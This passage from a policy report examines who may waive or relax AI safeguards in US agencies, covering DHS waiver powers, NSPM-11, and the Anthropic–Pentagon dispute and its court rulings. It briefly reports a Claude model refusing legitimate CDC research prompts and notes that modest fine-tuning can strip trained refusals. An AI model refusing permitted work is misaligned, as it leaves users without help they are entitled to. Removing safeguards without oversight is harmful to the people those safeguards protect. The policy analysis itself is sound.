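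The Chief AI Officer can also exempt a pilot program of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards by certifying it, although the agency must still apply them where practicable. The agency tracks these certifications centrally, but OMB's publication rule covers only waivers and determinations about impact.

Not all agencies have complied even with the main requirement, which was to put the safeguards in place by April 3, 2026, or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some of the agencies FedScoop asked had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. At that point, NASA's inventory still showed that nobody had completed an independent review of the agency's only high-impact use.

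### A Chief AI Officer who can waive prohibitions

In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave its Chief AI Officer a power much closer to approving a relaxation. Under the revised Directive 139-08, the officer may waive any of the directive's requirements, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. The officer cannot grant exceptions from law, regulation or government-wide policy. The directive covers the department's intelligence elements and national security systems, both of which fall outside OMB's waiver rules.

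DHS bars its staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of government benefits, and it bars improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. If a contractor has built one of these bans into a system as a filter or an instruction, a waiver would end the department's own objection to removing it.

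Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the officer could lift a prohibition indefinitely, without telling legislators or the public and without review by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies.

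Their criticism is stronger for some waivers than for others. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so a DHS officer who waives testing for a high-impact civilian system must still report to OMB, certify the waiver every year and publish a summary. But those duties apply to waivers of the minimum safeguards, and waiving one of DHS's own prohibitions would not obviously trigger them. They do not apply at all to national security systems. Bowman's description therefore seems right for the waivers that matter most.

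DHS may soon use its waiver power. In September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behavior in advance. The agency told FedScoop that it would assess any AI in that work against the directive, and FedScoop does not report that anyone has sought a waiver for it. The public knows the title of the official who can approve a waiver but very little about what that official will allow.

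### National security systems after June 2026

For about a year and a half, a published rule also specified who could approve waivers for national security AI. In October 2024, President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25. An accompanying framework prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact ones and set minimum practices for managing their risks. It let the Chief AI Officers of the agencies it covered waive those practices if they put their reasons in writing and reported each waiver to the president's national security adviser. These waivers applied to the risk practices, whereas the DHS officer can now waive outright prohibitions.

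President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 has no comparable framework for protecting rights. The text of NSPM-11 supports this objection, since it commits agencies to civil liberties in general terms and leaves the detailed rules for later.

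NSPM-11 has a waiver procedure, in section 3(b), but it covers which companies an agency may buy from. Trump directs the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies, in section 2(c), is that no company should be able to disable or materially modify a system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. This directive also covers subcontractors.

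Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions of up to one year when the relationship with the vendor is necessary for national security. Breaking Defense, for example, reads the memorandum as allowing a waiver for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency (NSA) uses. Such a waiver lets the agency keep using the product but does not change what the product will refuse to do. Someone who saw only that an agency had "granted an AI waiver" could easily confuse this vendor waiver with a DHS waiver of a prohibited use.

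Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires agency heads to report every exception in writing, "without designee", to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days of the grant. The head cannot delegate the report and so remains answerable for the exception. But the memorandum does not restrict who may grant the exception, so an agency head could let an undersecretary make the decisions and sign only the letters. Section 3(b) requires no report outside the White House.

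The governance policy required by section 3(c) might name who can approve relaxations. The Committee on National Security Systems and the OMB director had 90 days to issue the policy, which was to include implementation and reporting requirements and match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A close match would probably give Chief AI Officers a waiver power that they could not delegate, but the qualification lets the drafters choose something else. Trump re-established the committee about a week after signing NSPM-11. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it, and the Pentagon, the NSA, OMB and the Director of National Intelligence's office have seats, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. Some of the agencies most likely to want relaxations are therefore helping to write the rules on who approves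 them.

The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, 2026. As of early October, neither the committee nor OMB appears to have published the policy, so the public does not know whether it exists in a restricted form or names approvers. Section 3(d) also calls for a classified annex by the same date, which would be an obvious place to name them. Section 3(e) requires agencies to update their own policies and review them every year. The DHS directive took effect in September and covers national security systems, so it may be an early result of NSPM-11, though neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop connects the two.

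For now, the published text is clearest about who is accountable. Section 2(d) holds commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law and civil liberties protections. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* includes assessments by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, thinks keeping humans accountable is the right approach and sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He doubts the approach will work unless the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the memorandum does not settle who decides what AI may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to decide.

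Both points matter for a commander who has to answer for a system whose limits someone else changed. If no rule names the approver, the commander may not know that a relaxation happened or whom to ask about it. It would be fair to hold the commander accountable only if the approval chain were visible at least inside the government. Bills from Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand would specify approvers in statute for some military uses.

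### When the wrong signer voids the decision

NSPM-11 ends with a clause, common in presidential directives, stating that it creates no right enforceable in court. OMB likewise states that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public. If a deputy signed a waiver that only the Chief AI Officer may grant, OMB could object, but someone the system had wrongly flagged could not sue based on the memorandum alone. Under US wiretap law, by contrast, the signer's identity does have legal force.

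Section 2516 of title 18 of the US Code, part of a 1968 act, lists who may authorize an application to a federal judge for a wiretap. The list now runs from the attorney general down to certain deputy assistant attorneys general whom the attorney general has specially designated. An FBI agent who wants the wiretap corresponds to the user, the Justice Department official decides whether the government may ask, and the judge approves. Another section requires the application and the judge's order to identify the official who authorized the request.

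The original list included only the attorney general and any assistant attorney general he had specially designated. In 1970, federal agents investigating drug sales in Baltimore wanted to tap Dominic Giordano's telephone. The papers that went to the judge named an assistant attorney general, Will Wilson, as the authorizing official. But Sol Lindenbaum, executive assistant to Attorney General John Mitchell, had approved the request and put Mitchell's initials on it. Lindenbaum was satisfied from earlier cases that Mitchell would have agreed.

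The government argued that a general statute allows the attorney general to delegate any of his functions. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected this argument and suppressed the evidence, because Congress had deliberately limited the power to authorize wiretap applications to the officials on the list. The Court relied partly on a Senate report, which said that if abuses occurred, "the lines of responsibility lead to an identifiable person". It did not matter that Lindenbaum had probably guessed Mitchell's view correctly, because Congress wanted the judgment of a particular senior official and nobody had asked Mitchell for his.

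The Court decided a companion case, *United States v. Chavez*, on the same day. The papers for one wiretap again wrongly named Wilson as the approving official, but this time Mitchell had approved the request himself, and a narrow majority let the government use the evidence. Suppression thus depends more on who actually made the decision than on whether the record is accurate. Even with a published approval chain, the record may name someone other than the official who properly made the decision, and a court may tolerate the error.

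The comparison with AI has limits. Giordano could challenge the wiretap because prosecutors wanted to use the recordings against him, so a court examined the paperwork. An agency that relaxes a model's restrictions to sort intelligence reports or suggest targets may never take the results to court, so nobody outside the agency would see who signed. A statute that names the approver as precisely as section 2516 does could still have little effect unless it also gives someone a reason and an opportunity to check the signature.

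The United Kingdom publishes the ranks of officials who may approve the use of a much more routine power. Schedule 4 to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lists the public bodies that may obtain communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content). For each body, it gives the types of data, the purposes, and the minimum rank of the "designated senior officer" who may approve a request. A police inspector can approve access to data that identifies a phone's user, but more revealing data, such as call records, requires a superintendent's approval. The schedule also gives a grade for each of the intelligence agencies. The act generally bars officers from approving requests in investigations they are working on, so they cannot normally approve their own requests.

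Schedule 4 is perhaps the best evidence that a government can publish who may approve requests without exposing its operations. A suspect who reads it learns that a superintendent may approve a request for his call records, but not whether one has done so. A similar schedule for AI could let an official equivalent to an inspector approve a relaxation that reduces mistaken refusals to handle classified text, and require a much more senior official to approve the profiling of people who are not under investigation.

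Approval by senior British officers did not satisfy the European Court of Justice, which held in December 2016 that, except in urgent cases, a court or an independent body should review requests for retained communications data before the authorities get access. The British government responded with regulations in 2018 that moved most police requests to an independent office under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Designated senior officers still approve urgent requests and most national security requests, so the published ranks matter most for these requests, which outsiders are least able to check.

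## Whether the developer can refuse

The approvers on a published list of ranks or offices all work for the government. A relaxation may also need the agreement of the company that built the AI, the only party to the decision that does not answer to the head of the agency. Whether the company can refuse depends on what the parties signed and on whose staff operate the software. Based on the 2026 contracts and court filings, a developer might be in any of four positions.

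| Developer's position | What it can do about a relaxation | What remains on an air-gapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual veto | Withhold a permission the agency needs, and sue or terminate if the agency goes ahead anyway | The legal right, though the developer may never learn of a breach |
| Technical veto | Keep a filter on, or restore it, because its own staff operate the filter | No control in real time; only the limits it trained into the model and the power to withhold the next version |
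| Right to be consulted | Hear about the request and object before the agency decides | The right on paper, which depends on the agency's candor |
| No veto | Decline to renew the contract; it may even owe the agency technical help | The same |

A company can have a contractual right to refuse certain uses of its model without the technical means to block them. Anthropic was in this position, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin signed on August 27. Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon used, had a monitoring tool that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Lin calls the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic would have had a claim for breach of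 contract, but it had no obvious way to detect the violation.

The developer loses its technical veto when it delivers the model to a network it cannot reach. The refusals it trained into the model remain, and they may frustrate an officer as much as a filter would. But nobody at the company considers the officer's request or can change the answer, so trained refusals are a fixed limit rather than a veto. Researchers have repeatedly shown, however, that a modest amount of extra training can remove such refusals, and an agency that holds the model's files could do this itself.

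A right to be consulted is useful because it lets the developer warn the agency when a requested change will make the model less reliable. It also makes the developer's staff witnesses to each request.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil chatbot service. The department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

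Anthropic had already made substantial concessions. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. Its public help page gives the first as an example of an exception but doesn't mention the other two, and it lists malicious cyber operations among the bans that stay in place. Anthropic may not regard a military cyber operation as malicious, but the public still learned of the other two permissions from a lawsuit rather than from the page that explains the company's exceptions.

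On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor by ordering the department to include "any lawful use" language in any contract for AI services. Meanwhile Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was trading draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it provide Claude without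 the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3 under two statutes. Congress wrote these laws mainly to deal with compromised suppliers, and they let the department keep a company's products out of its own contracts and its contractors' work.

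Michael wrote the government's justification, a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. It relied largely on the claim that Anthropic could still access its models through a back door after the Pentagon installed them. The government has since abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", and it complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

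The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made a stronger version of this argument to the federal appeals court in Washington in May. She spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that insists on two bans during negotiations might insist on a third during a war. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that doesn't trust the model can stop buying it.

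Anthropic's own case was partly about reliability. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from doubts about the department's operations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI creates capabilities that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. In his public statement, he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

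### Two courts and two statutes

Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it the hearing due process requires, and exceeded the statute behind one of the designations. She noted that the department kept negotiating after the March 3 designation and wrote "we are very close here". CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that her order does not require the government to use Anthropic or stop it from choosing another company.

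The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviews designations under that law directly. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1.

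The majority did not need to find that Anthropic had bad intentions. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute Lin interpreted concerns the risk of an "adversary" compromising a system, while the supply chain act covers "any person" who might manipulate one. The majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access after delivery. It also considered it sufficient that Anthropic could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the act to require malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

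According to Steptoe, two other pieces of evidence helped persuade the majority. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would breach the company's terms. The agency was presumably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts in 2025. Lin found that Anthropic had promptly worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. The refusals were therefore used against Anthropic even though it had relaxed its restrictions when the customer needed it to. The assertion about the Pentagon operation is harder to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic never objected to particular operations, unless the operation was hypothetical.

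On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

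Under either ruling, a developer may refuse to sign and the Pentagon may buy from someone else. The courts disagree about what the government may do after that. If the September decision stands, the department can exclude the developer from other companies' defense work and treat its restrictions as a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) concludes that agencies could now use the act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government says it needs. A contractual veto would still be lawful, but a company with many defense contractors among its customers might not be able to afford one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that won't send employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

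### What Google and OpenAI agreed to

Google appears to have no veto. Its April agreement requires it to help adjust filters on request and gives it no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, according to a report by The Information relayed by The Star. The reported text also describes the system as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That wording is closer to an expectation than a ban, and Google would have trouble enforcing it on a network where it cannot see the queries.

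Under these terms, if officials need Google's engineers to change a filter, someone at the company would still learn that the agency wanted the change, even though nobody there could refuse. The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether the requirement to "help" has exceptions, or whether the agency can change the filters without Google once the model is on its network.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement. It claims full discretion over its safety mechanisms, and it said in a February blog post that the deployment would run only in the cloud, that OpenAI would operate the filters, and that it would not supply models without safety training. If this is accurate, OpenAI has a technical veto. The contract extract in the same post allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation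 or department policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Most of these limits follow the government's own rules. If the department rewrote its policy on human control, the autonomous weapons clause would become looser without a contract amendment. OpenAI's discretion over filters therefore matters more than its published restrictions, because it does not depend on government policy. But OpenAI has published only its own description of that discretion and a short extract, and the oversight section of the February 27 amendment remains redacted.

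If one of OpenAI's filters blocked an analyst's lawful request, the department could argue that it bought access for all lawful purposes. OpenAI could answer that permission to use the system is not a promise that the system will comply. The published extract doesn't settle which would be right.

The public knows Anthropic's terms from a court order, which summarizes the Pentagon policy and gives only examples of what the policy permitted. Google's terms are known from a news organization that saw or heard about the agreement, and OpenAI's from the company itself. These sources are listed roughly from most to least reliable, though the court relied partly on declarations from Anthropic's staff, which the government did not dispute.

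### Section 2(c) and changes in the other direction

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, which the White House issued in June, directs agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that neither a company nor an adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after "materially modify".

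It is not clear how much of the sentence that phrase qualifies. If it applies only to modifications, no company may keep the means to switch off a fielded system, even with the government's consent. If it applies to the whole list, an agency could approve a contract that lets the developer suspend service. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adopts the second reading and treats the sentence as a ban on "kill switches" that the government has not approved. That reading is more workable, because whoever runs a cloud service can always cut it off, so the first reading would rule out cloud-hosted AI for any important mission.

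The rule restricts what a company is able to do, so it would cover even a developer that has never interfered with a customer. OpenAI says its own staff run the filters under its deal, which sounds like a capability to prevent use. The deal predates the memorandum by more than three months, and neither side has said publicly whether the department later approved or changed the arrangement.

Section 2(c) does not stop a developer from declining to sell, because refusing to sign does not prevent anyone from using a system already in the field. It also does not clearly forbid limits that a developer trains into a model before delivery, if the government knows about them. But the same section says that the systems agencies adopt must be "steerable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives. An agency could cite this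 definition to ask for a model with fewer fixed refusals.

The president also does not specify whose approval counts. "Federal Government knowledge and approval" could mean the agency head's signature or an email from a program manager. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw and wants to tighten a filter on a system already in use needs to know whose approval to get, particularly if the officer it contacts would prefer the looser setting.

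A matching rule for changes the government wants might bar agencies from materially loosening a system's restrictions unless someone outside the requesting office knows about it. That could be the developer, an inspector general or a committee of Congress. NSPM-11 has no such rule. Its closest provision requires testing systems for reliability and security, which might reveal that a relaxed model performs badly but not that the wrong person relaxed it.

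Other public rules cover parts of the gap. OMB's civilian memorandum calls for a new impact assessment after a significant modification. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, goes further. It requires named senior officials to review certain weapons before development, before fielding, and again if an approved system's algorithms or intended targets change substantially. NSPM-11 ordered an update to that directive by early September. Neither rule requires an agency to tell the developer anything. The bills before Congress would add some reporting duties, but for now the published rules require a company to get the government's approval for its changes and leave the government free to make its own.

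### A review body that cannot block a deal

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, drafted the framework mentioned earlier that would tie hosting to the risk of the use. It also proposes a way for a company to refuse deals, or at least make accepting them harder. Seven senior employees would review government contracts against two standards. One requires human control over each use of force, and the other forbids AI profiling of people not already under investigation. Of the seven, at least four would come from AI research, two from the company's public-sector teams, and one from outside AI.

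Contracts that might fall under either standard would go to the review body before signing. It would normally have ten business days to review them, with one possible extension of the same length. If it found a contract non-compliant, the company could still sign, but only if the chief scientist or the chief executive authorized it and explained the decision to the body in writing. If a majority of the body still disagreed, the override would go into a yearly report to all employees who work on the company's AI. A finding supported by at least six of the seven members, or five in cases about the use of force, would also go to a committee of the board.

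The report would give the number of overrides and the level of the executive who made them, but not the findings, which the company's lawyers would treat as privileged. Employees assigned to a deployment could learn more by asking for its compliance status. If they learned that leadership had overridden a finding, they could decline to continue working on the deployment.

Nobody could remove or alter the monitoring, usage records or means of suspension without the body's approval, but the company could adjust refusals and output filters for legitimate operational needs through its ordinary review. Turner considers disabling the tools that would reveal misuse more dangerous than relaxing the system. That seems right, since a company can correct a relaxation if it can still detect misuse.

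Licenses for air-gapped copies, which the company could not monitor, would expire after twelve months, so the company could refuse to renew them each year. Turner would accept an "any lawful use" clause only if the body's cleared members and the company's general counsel could read the government's legal memoranda and a neutral auditor checked compliance. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to agree to these terms while at least eight other companies offer lawful use without them.

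The plan depends heavily on the threat of embarrassment. The chief scientist would appoint the body's members, could remove them with a written explanation, and would be one of the two people whose overrides the body counts. To compensate, Turner would require thirty days' notice to staff, with disclosure of unresolved findings, before anyone could weaken or dissolve the body. This would probably make it hard to abolish quietly. But the report would go only to employees, so the public and Congress would not see it unless an employee leaked it. Still, Turner's plan names the people who may say yes on the company's behalf, unlike Anthropic's published policy on government exceptions.

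### Whether a company should hold a veto

The case against a private veto starts with accountability. Voters choose a president, who appoints a defense secretary, and Congress can question both, while nobody elects the chief executive of an AI company. Hegseth made this point in his remark about vendors with no veto, and Amodei accepted much of it in his statement about military decisions.

A second worry is about reliability during military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he worries about a supplier that accepts the business while keeping that control, which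 might leave commanders unsure whether a tool will work when they need it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

This argument is much stronger against a technical veto than against a contractual one. A filter that the company can tighten overnight could fail a unit in the field. If a clause has banned the same two uses since the start of the contract, commanders know what to plan around and can buy another system for those uses. Lin found that Anthropic had only the clause. Swingle's point about "new red lines" is the best reply, because a supplier may return at renewal with more demands. But the Pentagon could refuse those or go elsewhere. Trained refusals fall in between, because they don't change after delivery but nobody can list them all in advance, as the CDC's experience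 with the commercial version showed.

One argument for a veto is that the developer often knows better than its customer where a model fails, and an agency under pressure may discount the developer's warnings. A veto also gives one more party the power to refuse to take part, as software replaces the clerks and analysts who once could have refused. Finally, if the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, a contract allowing "any lawful use" permits things that no legislature considered.

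MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a narrower argument from seventeen former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They predict that developers would build fewer safeguards in the first place, which would affect civilian customers as well. Nobody has tested this prediction yet. The number of companies that accepted lawful-use terms soon after the designation is consistent with it, but those companies may equally have wanted the business that Anthropic lost.

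A single company's veto may achieve little in any case. By May the Pentagon had eight other suppliers for its classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal probably affected which model the military used more than what the military could do. A veto would constrain the government if all the leading developers held one, or if the refusing company's model were much better than the rest, which may sometimes be true. The former officials cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber capabilities, as a sign of what the government might lose by excluding Anthropic.

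A private veto is also an unchecked power in Pettit's sense. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon in private negotiations, and it could have dropped the last two the same way. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Citizens who feel safer because a company can refuse are relying on it to stay willing to do so.

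### Publishing whether a veto exists

People who disagree about whether developers should have a veto can still agree that the public should know whether one exists. Those who think no company should be able to refuse a lawful order have reason to want a public record that there is no veto, because statutes and officials are then the only limits and voters should judge them accordingly. Those who favor vetoes have reason to want proof that a claimed one is real.

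Hegseth's published January memorandum shows that the Pentagon intends to buy AI only on lawful-use terms, but not whether a particular supplier still runs its own filters, as OpenAI says it does, or must help loosen them, as Google reportedly must. An agency could publish those details in a line or two for each contract by stating which of the four positions in the table the developer holds and who at the company may exercise any veto.

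Such a statement might have prevented part of the Anthropic dispute. Michael's memorandum rested largely on the belief that the company had a back door into its deployed models, and the government dropped that belief only during litigation. If the contract had carried a public statement that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, officials, reporters and the company's lawyers could have challenged the back-door claim within days.

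If a developer announces that its staff can switch off a military system, a hostile intelligence service learns whom to bribe, threaten or hack. This is a good reason to withhold the technical details, the engineers' names and perhaps which system is involved. It is a weaker reason to hide the form of the veto, since an adversary can probably guess that a cloud-hosted model has an operator who can stop it.

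According to Judge Lin, the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while according to the appeals court, the cause was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and the criticism played no part. A developer reading both decisions would see little advantage in publicizing its power to refuse. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to come from companies that expect no trouble over it, and a duty to publish would have to fall on the agency.

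## Whether legislators must be told

Confidentially telling a few dozen legislators about a relaxation would be a smaller step than publishing it, but the AI rules described so far rarely require even that. Civilian waivers go to OMB, and vendor exceptions under NSPM-11 go to the White House. Critics of the DHS power to waive prohibited uses say it carries no duty to tell Congress.

*Notice* is a duty to tell legislators of a decision, before or after it takes effect. It does not by itself let them stop the decision. Its usefulness depends on what triggers it, who receives it, when it is due, what it must contain, and what the recipients can do next. A weakness in any one of these can make the others ineffective. For example, a law might require a full report to two committees within an hour of any waiver, but the committees would still hear nothing if officials loosened filters without calling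 the decision a waiver.

### What the president must report about covert action

The most developed duty to notify Congress in US law is probably the one for covert action, which is activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Congress enacted most of the statute, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093), in 1991 and tightened it in 2010.

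The president may authorize a covert action only after determining that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The president must put that determination in a written finding. In an emergency the president can decide first, but must record the decision at the time and produce the written finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve something that has already happened. The finding must name every agency that will take a significant part, and no agency may spend money on the operation until the president has issued it.

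The president must then report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. If "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, the president may tell only eight members of Congress: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, and the two party leaders in each chamber. A president who tells nobody in advance must explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the statute does not define.

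When only the eight receive a finding, they also get a written explanation of why the president excluded their colleagues. The other committee members receive a general description of the limited notice. Within 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access to the finding or give the eight a new statement of reasons. If access remains limited, the president must make the same choice again within another 180 days. The president must also record which members received notice, and when.

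Subsection (d) is the most relevant part for AI. It requires the same kind of notice for any significant change in a covert action that the president has already approved, and for any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider, among other things, whether it carries a significant risk of loss of life, needs an expansion of existing authorities, or could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it leaked. Legislators who know about an operation should therefore also be told when its limits change.

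An earlier agreement shows why Congress wanted such a rule. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a deal between the Senate intelligence committee and William Casey, President Ronald Reagan's director of central intelligence. A 1986 addendum promised the committee notice before the first delivery of major military equipment in an operation already under way, whether or not a higher official had to approve the shipment. A few months earlier, Reagan had signed a finding that authorized secret missile transfers to Iran, and his administration had not told the committee. Congress found out that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported the sales.

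The statute excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional military and law enforcement activities. Most of what an intelligence agency would do with a language model is collection or analysis, so a relaxation would seldom need a finding. The president must still keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency plans. The executive judges which activities are significant, and there is no fixed deadline for reporting them. Under the same chapter of the U.S. Code, an agency does not need the committees' approval before starting an activity, but the president must promptly report illegal intelligence activity.

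### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113) in March. It would ban the Defense Department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, from using it to monitor or target people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, and from letting autonomous weapons use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive only the autonomous weapons ban. He would have to do so personally, for up to a year at a time, and the bill does not clearly limit renewals.

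To get the waiver, the secretary would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. He would have to notify Congress within five days of a waiver for developing or fielding a weapon, or of any modification that substantially changes a waived system's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

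Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, S. 4656, followed on June 2. It covers a wider set of uses, which it calls high-consequence applications, including AI that supports lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the department's own networks, autonomous weapons, and analysis of individuals inside the United States. Before the department uses such an application in a real operation, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must find in writing that it has passed testing and legal review, among other requirements. The armed services committees must be notified 15 days before the first operational deployment of each category. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could instead notify them, with an explanation, up to 48 hours afterwards.

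Gillibrand also wants AI companies to report security incidents to the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to tell the committees. These incidents include "unauthorized alteration" of system prompts and safety filters, two of the settings a relaxation would change.

The later bill from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks has much the same incident deadlines. Its reports go to the Pentagon, and Banks told Vincent he wants to give the department "the visibility it needs". Unless another part of the bill provides for reports to Congress, a committee would have to ask the department for the information. A milder amendment on the same subject, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, calls for voluntary Pentagon guidance to contractors on insider threats and an assessment of the risks.

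| Rule | What triggers notice | Who receives it | Deadline | Main contents | Power it gives Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
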